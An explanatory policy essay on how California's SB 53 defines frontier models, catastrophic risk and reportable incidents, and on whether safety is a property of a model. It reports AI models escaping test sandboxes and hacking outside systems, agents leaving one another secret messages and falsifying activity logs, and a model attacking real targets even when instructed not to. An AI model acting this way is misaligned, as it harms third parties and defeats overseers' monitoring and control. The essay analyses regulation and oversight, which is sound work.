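The final SB 1047 would have let a state agency set new compute thresholds from 2027, an idea the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had proposed in its amendments. An early version of SB 53 would similarly have let the state's attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. But under a provision that CSIS quotes, an attorney general who came to think that poorly funded developers, or ones well behind the frontier, were creating catastrophic risks could only report this to the legislature and propose a solution.

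Legislators removed the power in September 2025 to satisfy opponents of the bill. Instead, the Department of Technology must review the three definitions every year and recommend changes, which only the legislature can make. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027.

The department must take five things into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal law
- the views of academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies
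- how early a developer can tell whether the law will apply
- how simple it is to tell
- whether people outside the company can verify it

The third and fourth items on the list strongly favour compute. The fifth should too, but McCandlish's disclosure shows how poorly outsiders can judge a model's compute while companies keep their figures secret. No item directly addresses whether a definition picks out the dangerous models, although the department must keep the law's general purpose in mind. A reviewer who followed the list closely could recommend keeping the 10^26 threshold because it is convenient, even after learning that it had missed some of the year's most capable models.

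Giving the job to a federal agency isn't a complete solution either. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that an agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, take comments and respond to them, which takes from several months to several years. White House review can add several more months.

Courts have also become less willing to defer to agencies. In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that a "small electric motor" could have up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower wasn't small. The department won because courts at the time had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright* (2024), so a judge would now decide which reading was better.

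A federal version of SB 1047's May text would invite the same kind of lawsuit. An agency would have to work out how much computation in 2028 was equivalent to 10^26 operations in 2024, and companies could challenge the answer. Congress could prevent this by explicitly giving an agency the task. But an agency authorized only to update a compute figure might not be able to replace compute when it stopped being a useful measure.

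### Other ways to draw the line

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. There are several alternatives to the present definition.

The smallest change would be to lower the threshold. A June proposal from Anthropic (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations, the figure the EU already uses, if they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would include a company that had raised billions from investors but not yet sold much. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals. That expectation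 makes the proposal look less self-serving.

Without the money tests, the lower threshold would bring in many more small firms, because 10^25 operations cost a tenth as much as 10^26 at the same price per operation. The threshold's main weakness is that it would become outdated. If efficiency doubled every year, then after about three years and four months developers could get the same performance from a tenth of the computation. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, and wants an agency to review the criteria at least once a year.

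Testing capabilities directly would avoid the problem of efficient models. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal AI centre develop a definition based on the capabilities that matter for catastrophic risks, and update it regularly. But benchmarks are immature, which deterred the EU's AI Office from this approach. A law based on tests of a finished model could also regulate only its release, not the decision to train it, which is a serious limitation if models can do harm inside the company before release.

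AI companies have been discussing pretraining loss, a measure somewhere between compute and capability. It shows how well a model has learned to predict text in the first stage of its training. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that each company use loss to help set limits that the company wouldn't pass until it could monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is excellent for research but doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ a great deal in what they can do.

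A moving threshold would keep the category small. Kumar and Manning's version covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, which comes to a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. However, applying it requires knowing how large the largest run was. If one company trained a model with 2 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26, and every Claude model below 10^26 would be even further below it. A developer also couldn't be sure in advance whether its model would be covered, because that would depend on what its competitors did.

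American chemicals law has another kind of moving line. Companies need permission to make a "new" substance, meaning one that isn't on the Environmental Protection Agency's list. A law could similarly treat a model as frontier until regulators understood it. This would fit the original reason for the 10^26 line better than any number does, but regulators would still need a way to decide when they understood a model well enough.

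Revenue tests are the easiest to check, since companies already keep accounts. In the summer of 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a $100 million revenue test to SB 53 to avoid burdening startups, and legislators raised it to $500 million that September. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* had earlier suggested a threshold of either about $100 million in revenue or about $1 billion in research or capital spending. A pending Michigan bill uses computing costs instead, and covers companies that spend over $5 million on a model and over $100 million on all their models in a year.

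These amounts have little to do with danger. A company with $400 million in revenue can train a model as dangerous as a company with $600 million can. California's test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a fast-growing company may enter the stricter tier months after releasing the model that warranted it. Financial tests work well for deciding which companies can afford heavy duties, but poorly for deciding whose models need checking.

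The most workable arrangement would probably combine several of these. A line at 10^25 with a revenue or spending test would cover the large developers predictably, and an agency could be allowed to add a model below the line if tests showed it was dangerous. The May version of SB 1047 had a similar aim but left developers to guess whether their models qualified.

### What California and Congress are considering

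In November 2026 California's Government Operations Agency published the report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Its recommendations, as the Governor of California summarizes them in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), are much wider in scope than SB 53. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

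The summary gives no compute figure. Taken literally, "all" would include a three-person firm making a booking assistant for dentists, which could hardly afford independent testing at every stage. The summary also mentions independent oversight for "powerful" models and emergency shutdowns for "dangerous" ones, so legislators would still need a way to identify them.

On 7 December Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly committee that examined SB 53, introduced AB 1. The bill would lower the compute threshold to 10^25, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the text. Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill and says that it and a second bill introduced the same day carry out the November report's recommendations and in places go further.

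Congress is further behind. In the summer of 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that the Senate Commerce Committee planned to consider frontier legislation within weeks. In November, Newsom was still complaining that the federal government had created no meaningful oversight. The most specific text is a bipartisan House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which uses California's current definition.

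The companies' own federal proposals vary in how much detail they give about scope. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* finds that OpenAI's proposal covers preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws, in far more detail than how to define thresholds. This is risky because a federal law could override the states' rules for models that it doesn't itself cover.

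Even without preemption, a federal definition could affect California. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, as far as the purposes of the state law allow. If Congress passed the House draft before SB 53 was amended, the department would have a legal reason to recommend the 10^26 threshold that Bauer-Kahan is trying to replace.

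## "Catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident": which events must be reported

SB 53's compute threshold determines which companies the law covers. Much of what those companies must do depends on two other definitions. Large developers must assess and manage "catastrophic risk", and every frontier developer must report any "critical safety incident" to the state. The second definition had its first real test in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models left a test environment and broke into another company's systems. California's emergency officials concluded that the law didn't require a report.

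### What counts as catastrophic

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection sets out the final text. A risk is catastrophic if it meets all of these conditions:

- It is foreseeable and material.
- It comes from a frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model.
- The model would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.
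- The harm would come from a single incident.
- In that incident the model would do one of three things: give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

For a risk to be catastrophic, SB 53 requires both the large harm and one of the three ways a model could cause it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists these as alternatives, so a model that escaped its user's control would count as a catastrophic risk even if it could do no damage.

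The "single incident" condition also excludes large losses that come from many separate incidents. If a model working by itself stole $10,000 from each of 200,000 people, the losses would total $2 billion, but a court might well treat the thefts as 200,000 separate incidents.

The law also exempts four things: information that people could already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, lawful activity by the federal government, harm involving other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm, and a fall in the value of shares. The last exemption is sensible because a single embarrassing announcement can reduce a company's market value by a billion dollars.

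### What counts as an incident

There are four kinds of critical safety incident. A model's weights are, roughly, its trained parameters.

| Event | What else the law requires |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or takes a frontier model's weights without authorization | Somebody dies or suffers bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materializes | Harm results |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model | Somebody dies or suffers bodily injury |
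| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

Only the last kind can occur before anyone is harmed. One injured person is enough for the first and third kinds, but property damage alone is not. If a developer lost control of a model that then caused $900 million of damage without injuring anyone, the event would not fall under any of the first three kinds.

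A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can also report incidents through a portal on Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center page.

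### How the definitions changed

In July 2025 the bill still set the threshold at 100 deaths and had companies report to the attorney general, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, questioned Wiener about the figure at a hearing, and the final version uses 50. "We had to pick a number," Wiener's communications director explained, according to San Francisco Public Press.

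The amendments of 5 September that lowered this number also narrowed the reporting rule for model weights, a less noticeable change that mattered more. The July draft would have required companies to report the theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, if it could lead to safety risks. The final law requires a report only if someone is hurt. If a criminal group copied a model's weights in March, removed its safeguards in April and used it to injure people in June, the company would have had to warn the state in March or early April under the July draft, but not until June under the final law.

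Legislators also merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk" and added several of the exemptions. The committee describes the changes as a response to opponents' concerns. When San Francisco Public Press asked who had requested particular edits, Wiener's staff said they were unable to answer.

New York's legislature set a lower threshold for reporting. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in 2025 would require developers to report, within 72 hours, events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", including a model's theft or escape. A spokesman for the bill's Senate author confirmed that this could include events that hadn't yet led to harm.

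New York amended the RAISE Act in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) still gives the reporting deadline as 72 hours. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the two states with Illinois, notes that Illinois also requires incident reports. A short deadline is useful in an emergency only if the event meets the definition of a reportable incident.

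### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack with their safeguards reduced or switched off. The models got out of the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions in the intrusion between 9 and 13 July, according to a Politico report quoted in a background paper by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Hugging Face stopped the attack itself, days before OpenAI connected it to the testing. OpenAI then voluntarily disclosed its role.

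Whether SB 53 required a report depends on three questions.

The first question is whether a frontier model was involved, since the duty applies only to incidents pertaining to one. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, later said the incident fell outside the rules because of the compute threshold. Bauer-Kahan told a legislative hearing on 10 August that no company was known to have met the law's thresholds when it passed. However, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.5 exceeded the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. That would make OpenAI a frontier developer, but it wouldn't show that the models in this incident were frontier models.

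The second question is whether the event was of a listed kind. Loss of control seems the obvious candidate, but OpenAI's representative, John Lindsay, said at the hearing that the phrase has both technical and legal meanings and that he couldn't yet classify the incident (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026).

The third question, whether the required harm occurred, has a much clearer answer. There were no reports of deaths or injuries, or of damage anywhere near $1 billion.

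Official sources suggest that this third answer explains why the law didn't cover the hack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told the hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. He could conceivably have meant the compute threshold, but a spokesperson for the office later said that the law wasn't meant to require a report every time an AI company was involved in a cybersecurity incident, which concerns the type of event rather than the size of the model. The committee's background paper also describes reportable incidents as those that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The models may also have been below the compute threshold, but the state did not need to determine that.

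The state was arguably wrong, because the fourth kind of incident doesn't require harm. The law's exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking, although KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running. In late August METR and Redwood Research, two research groups OpenAI had allowed to investigate, reported that OpenAI's agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. Falsifying logs looks very much like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring.

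The remaining condition is "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could argue that models looking for test answers are far from causing a billion dollars of damage. A critic could reply that around 700 agents joined the attack, and that the same behaviour directed at a hospital network might kill people. Both readings seem defensible. METR and Redwood published their findings after Snow testified, so we can't infer from his answer how the office would treat the falsified logs.

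### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Wiener thinks the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required OpenAI to report its models' hack of Hugging Face. He told Mission Local that an event could trigger the bill in several ways, and its wording supports him. Developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a "critical harm" in one of several ways, such as a model acting by itself other than at a user's request, or a critical failure of the developer's controls. OpenAI had told its models to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face. The critical harms, which did not have to occur for an incident to be reportable, included mass casualties and certain kinds of damage of at least $500 million, half of SB 53's figure.

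Wiener's claim still depends on the models' compute. The final SB 1047 used the same compute threshold as SB 53, so if McCandlish is right about why the rules didn't cover the incident, SB 1047 wouldn't have covered it either.

His opponents mostly haven't argued about coverage. Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, two members of Congress who had urged Newsom to veto the bill, told Mission Local that they didn't regret it. Khanna thinks regulation should be federal, and wants a national institute to regulate reinforcement learning, which he blames for the incident. Newsom's spokesperson replied that the governor had since signed SB 53, a law "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". This is a weak defence on coverage, because the law's annual review covers only the definitions that determine which models and companies it applies to, not the definition of a critical safety incident.

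A duty to report the July attack on Hugging Face would not have prevented it either. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, considers the mandatory audits in SB 1047 more important, which might have led OpenAI to improve its controls beforehand. Earlier reports might have helped too. OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May, and Reuters has linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website that month. If the state had known about either event, it could have asked questions two months before the attack.

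### What near misses can teach

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Aviation regulators treat near misses as a main source of safety information, partly because of a crash in December 1974. A TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had made nearly the same mistake and just missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no good system for warning other airlines.

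In 1976 the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System to collect such warnings. NASA runs it, so pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the agency that can suspend their licences. NASA removes names from the reports before sharing them, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

Serious accidents are rare, so a rule that counts only accidents produces very little information. Suppose that one AI escape in 200 injures somebody. After 20 escapes, the chance that even one has led to an injury is

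1 − 0.995^20 ≈ 10%.

A state would therefore have received 20 reports if it required them for escapes, but probably none if it required them only for injuries.

One company's near miss can help another, as happened in 2026. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems after an outside evaluator had mistakenly left an internet connection open. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the August hearing that the OpenAI incident had prompted the review. She also said that one of the models involved was not a frontier model, so SB 53 wouldn't have required a report about that model whatever harm it had done.

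The legislature's findings in *California SB 53 September 2025* describe incident reporting as a way to inform the authorities promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks". A broader reporting rule would fit that purpose better than the one the law contains, because a risk that has already killed someone is hardly still emerging.

The definition will also affect what legislators learn later. From January 2027, the emergency office must send them and the governor an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If the office keeps to its view, the first summary will omit the most widely discussed AI incident of 2026, and a legislator who relied on it would underestimate how many AI incidents had occurred.

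### Why a high bar has defenders

A low threshold for reporting can produce enough reports to overwhelm the office that receives them. Suppose a law required a report whenever a model tried something outside its instructions during a test, and this happened in 1% of the runs that Anthropic reviewed. Anthropic alone would have had to file 1,410 reports. At two hours each, they would take one person 2,820 hours to read, which is well over a year's work. Only three of them would concern a break-in at a real organisation.

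Companies would also have reasons to report too much. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so a cautious lawyer will report an event even when unsure whether it qualifies, and a vague definition makes such doubt more common.

Companies may, however, search less for incidents if they expect each discovery to bring an investigation or a lawsuit. SB 53's deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident, and Anthropic discovered its three cases only because it searched for them. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the OpenAI hack. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, but it lets the emergency office and the attorney general pass them on.

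These are good arguments against a vague or punitive rule. They are less persuasive against near-miss reporting in general, because aviation has dealt with the same problems through confidentiality and limited protection from penalties. SB 53 already provides a partial alternative by requiring large developers to send the emergency office confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. An escape might come up in one of them, but the summaries cover assessments rather than events, and a company that judged the risk low might not mention it.

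### Proposals after the hack

In August, OpenAI became the first major AI company to ask California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The company wanted the law to cover models in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

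The word "could" is an improvement because it would cover some near misses. But the definition covers only dangers to third parties' confidential information. It would exclude a model that escaped and took over a company's computers without endangering such information, or one that sabotaged its own developer's safety monitoring. The request to cover models before release also addresses only part of the problem. SB 53 already applies to internal use, and its incident reports must state whether internal use was involved. In July, the requirement of harm was a bigger obstacle than the model's stage of development.

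Outside experts have focused on what the state would do with more reports. In November, Ziosi and her colleagues urged California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents and has a way to triage it. The state would be right to address this concern alongside a lower reporting threshold. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report, has since joined the emergency office.

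Later that month, California's Government Operations Agency recommended expanding incident reporting, after consulting the emergency office and a group of outside experts. The governor's summary refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The agency also wants companies to have verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state to have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Officials could hardly use that power in time if they heard about a loss of control 15 days later, or only after someone had been hurt. The summary doesn't specify which additional events companies would have to report.

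A short list of observable events would probably work better than a general test of increased risk. A rule could require developers to file a brief, confidential report whenever a model enters an outside system without permission or whenever someone takes a model's weights, and could keep the faster deadlines for events that threaten lives. Such a list would cover the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three cases, but not every odd result in a test log.

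Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 is the bill most likely to bring a change. Mowshowitz reports that Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas is a co-author, and expects the bill to pass in roughly its present form once legislators fix some technical problems. Its lower compute threshold would bring more models under SB 53, but legislators would also have to change the harm requirement to make incidents like the Hugging Face attack reportable.

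## "Model safety": whether a model can be safe apart from how it is used

California's threshold is based on the number of operations used to train a model, the EU's definition depends on what a model can do, and AI companies publish safety tests of each model they release. All three treat danger as a property of the model. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, March 2024) argues that this is usually a mistake. Companies were then putting a great deal of work into making models refuse harmful requests, but the essay argues that a model often lacks the information to identify them, because the harm depends on facts it hasn't been given.

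### The phishing email

A phishing email tricks someone into clicking a malicious link or opening a malicious attachment. In small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models can write persuasive phishing emails, tailored to a particular person from public information. But the text is an ordinary email, which might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open a document. The malicious part is in the document, which the attacker never shows to the model. A marketing department might ask for almost the same message.

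The model receives the same request whether the email is meant for phishing or for a legitimate purpose, so it has to treat both cases the same way. A developer who wanted to be certain that its model never wrote a phishing email would have to stop it from writing any emails.

A simple rule describes the developer's choice. Suppose that a share p of identical-looking requests come from people who intend harm. Refusing one of those prevents an amount of harm H, and refusing a harmless one costs its sender B. Refusing them all is worthwhile only if

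p × H > (1 − p) × B

If one request in 1,000 is for a phishing email, and refusing it saves the victims $500 on average, then refusing every request saves an average of 50 cents per request. If refusing a harmless email costs a dollar, refusing every request also costs an average of about a dollar per request, so the model should write the emails.

H includes only the harm that refusing would prevent. If the attacker could easily write the email himself or use another model, H is close to zero, however much damage the email does. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor want debates about downloadable models to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists. Research they took part in found that downloadable models add little risk when used to find software flaws automatically, but substantial risk when used to make sexual images of people without their consent.

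They make the same argument about biological weapons and disinformation. A would-be bioterrorist would mostly ask about ordinary laboratory biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be sure of not helping. A model that never wrote a false sentence could still summarize true news stories for someone who then added misleading context. They cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading posts had about 50 times the impact of false ones.

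The essay's claim is narrower than its title. It is mainly about misuse, and it says the argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias. It also allows exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. It originally listed sexual images made without consent as another exception, until a reader pointed out that a model can't know whether the person in the picture agreed. The corrected version notes that many developers refuse all requests for nudity anyway and calls this a worthwhile tradeoff, which in terms of the rule means that B is small enough. So even by the essay's own account, how much safety a developer can build into the model varies from case to case.

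### The same claim in older engineering

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in her 2011 book *Engineering a Safer World* that safety is a property of whole systems. For example, nobody can say whether a valve is safe without knowing about the plant it is in. She also distinguished safety from reliability, because accidents can happen even when every part works as specified.

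One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which was lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the landing legs jolted as they unfolded, and the software took the signal from their sensors to mean the craft had landed and shut down the engines about 40 metres up. Engineers had expected the jolt, and the software followed its specification, so testing the legs or the software alone would have found nothing wrong.

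Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology has applied Leveson's work to AI, treating the people and organisations around the software as part of the system. A 2023 opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, drew on the same tradition when it criticised the first AI Safety Summit. It said the "frontier model" agenda rested on dangerous assumptions and the summit looked increasingly like "safety washing".

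*AI Safety Is a Category Error*, an engineer's blog post, gives the example of an app that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". The app can't do much damage, however capable the model inside it is. If a clinic used the same design to label scans "tumour" or "no tumour", errors at the same rate could kill people.

The example works only if the restriction holds. In July 2026 OpenAI's models got out of a test environment that was supposed to isolate them. If a model can break out of the system around it, engineers can't judge the system without knowing how the model is likely to behave.

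### Reasons to make the model itself safer

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, replied that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or the place where people use it, and that blanket statements excluding either don't help. The reply separates the claim that nobody can judge a model's safety without a context from the claim that changing the model achieves little. The original essay treats these as one claim, but the second doesn't follow from the first. Whether a bottle of painkillers is safe depends on who gets hold of it, but a child-resistant cap is still worth putting on every bottle.

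Changes to the model matter most when a developer releases the weights. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch how people use it and suspend accounts that misuse it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that misuse is much easier to recognize afterwards, from an account's hundreds of requests, than by judging each request as it arrives. The developer can do neither once people run the model themselves, and they can remove any filter that came with it. The only safeguards left are those the developer built into the model before release.

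Those safeguards may not last. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on protein models whose developers had left dangerous material out of the training data. AISI found that leaving it out was effective and selective, but that the effect might not last if someone trained the model further. The case for safeguards inside the model is therefore strongest where they are hardest to preserve, so defences outside the model are also more important there.

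Some abilities are also dangerous enough to justify refusing nearly everyone. If only one request in 10,000 for a nerve agent recipe came from a poisoner, but refusing it prevented $1 billion of harm, each refusal would be worth $100,000 on average. Very few harmless requests are worth that much. Narayanan and Kapoor would question the $1 billion figure, because they argued that information about pathogens was already on the internet and that the hard steps were in the laboratory. That was a factual claim about the models of early 2024, and testers have to check it again for each generation.

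The argument that a model lacks the context to recognize misuse has weakened as companies have turned models into agents. An attacker who asks only for an email can hide the malicious attachment from the model, but one who has an agent research the victim, write the email, build the fake login page and collect the passwords gives it nearly all the context it would need to refuse.

### The same test with different models

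AISI's July 2026 incident makes it possible to separate the model's contribution from the setting's. Claude Mythos 5, with its safeguards off, attacked a real software project during a hacking exercise in which it was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The setting mattered because the model could not have reached anyone outside without an internet connection.

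Afterwards, researchers at AISI tested different models in the same setting. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated exercises. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and read the written reasoning to see why the models stopped when they did.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main stated reason for not attacking |
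|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

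Such large differences in the same exercises are good evidence that something about the model matters. Unlike the other model that never attacked, GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because an attack looked too difficult, so it might well attack in a setting where attacking was easier.

A second experiment recreated the original incident at the point just before the attack. The researchers edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 attacked in every run, though when the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

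This is very different from the phishing case, because the model had the relevant context and acted harmfully anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor were writing mainly about misuse, so the result doesn't refute them, but it does count against using their title as a general rule.

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did much better, though perhaps partly because they recognized the test. Mythos 5's reasoning raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it would behave as intended) in only 2% of runs. The newer Claude models' reasoning did so much more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. Newer models also don't always behave better. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra attacked more often than its predecessors. This result is hard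 to interpret too, because in 89% of runs Astra's reasoning stated that its tool results were fabricated.

AISI has since tightened security around its tests. AISI (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. That is sensible even for a model that scores zero, because the score comes from simulations that the model may have recognized.

### How safety became a score

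Mythos 5 would have looked considerably safer than it was if testers had only asked it questions. Many safety benchmarks test models this way. They turn a concern such as honesty or ethics into questions with correct answers and report the model's score as a percentage. Developers like these scores because they make models easy to compare. But a score describes only the model, not who will use it or for what, and a model may score higher simply because it is better at answering questions.

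Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how often this happens. They worked in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of several dozen language models on standard tests of ability, such as mathematics and medical questions, and put all the tests on a common scale.
2. They combined each model's results into one capability score, using the weighted mixture of tests along which the models differed most. For chat models, this single number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results.
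3. They ranked the models by capability and again by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

The third step uses Spearman's rank correlation. With n models, and d the difference between a model's two ranks, it is (if there are no ties)

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose both lists rank five models in the same order, except that the top two are swapped. Two of the rank differences are 1 and the rest are 0, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. Identical rankings give 100%, and opposite ones give −100%.

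On ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognizes everyday moral considerations, the correlation with capability was 82.2%. That is about as high as the correlation between the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. On MACHIAVELLI, which records how harmfully models behave in text adventure games, the correlation was −49.9%, so more capable models tended to behave worse. This gap between moral knowledge and conduct resembles the gap between Mythos 5's answers and its actions.

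Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. Safetywashing needn't be deliberate. Papers by safety teams tend to count as safety research by default, and researchers have reason to describe their work as safety when they apply for grants. It can also happen despite a benchmark's own instructions. One bias test included a set of easier questions as a comparison, and Google DeepMind reported results on those questions as a measure of safety.

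Calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, shows how the mistake can arise from the arithmetic. Suppose Model A is right 90% of the time and always says it is 90% sure, while Model B is right 60% of the time and always says it is 60% sure. Both are perfectly calibrated. A common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), and lower is better:

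- Model A: 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09
- Model B: 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

Model A gets a much better score only because it knows more. A measure of the calibration error alone would give both models zero.

Ren and colleagues propose defining "AI safety" in machine learning as research goals that can be separated empirically from general progress in capability. This is a good rule for spending research money, since whatever improves with scale will probably improve anyway, but it is a poor account of what makes a product safe. A medical model that gives fewer wrong answers harms fewer patients, even if the improvement came entirely from a bigger training run. The correlations they report also come from models that ranged from tiny to very large for 2024, so they may be weaker among the leading models that a regulator has to compare.

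Later results support the distinction between knowledge and conduct. In 2025 Richard Ren and others published MASK, a benchmark that first establishes what a model takes to be true and then pressures it to say otherwise. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. In AISI's simulations, attacks became more common from Opus 4.8 to the more capable Mythos 5, and from GPT-5.5 through GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. The later Claude models did not follow that pattern, so conduct doesn't have to worsen as capability increases.

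### Where the model ends

Anyone assigning safety duties to models or to systems needs to know where one ends and the other begins. To see how others have drawn that line, Sun and colleagues screened 896 academic papers, kept 37, and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents by hand. They found that most official definitions, including those of international standards bodies, the American standards agency NIST and the EU, derive from a few texts by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. Those texts drew on a well-known AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig.

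The OECD has changed what it means by "model." In 2019, a model was a representation of the system's surroundings, like a self-driving car's internal map of the road. By 2024, the term also covered the component that produces the system's outputs, and Sun and colleagues count five different descriptions of a model in the OECD's document from that year. The OECD said explicitly that its definition of an AI system did not address who was liable for what, but the EU then built on the OECD's terms in a law that assigns duties.

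To fix this, Sun and colleagues would define the model as only its trained parameters and architecture. The standing instructions a company gives a chatbot, and a database the chatbot looks things up in, are therefore part of the system. A small set of extra parameters trained to adjust the model is part of the model.

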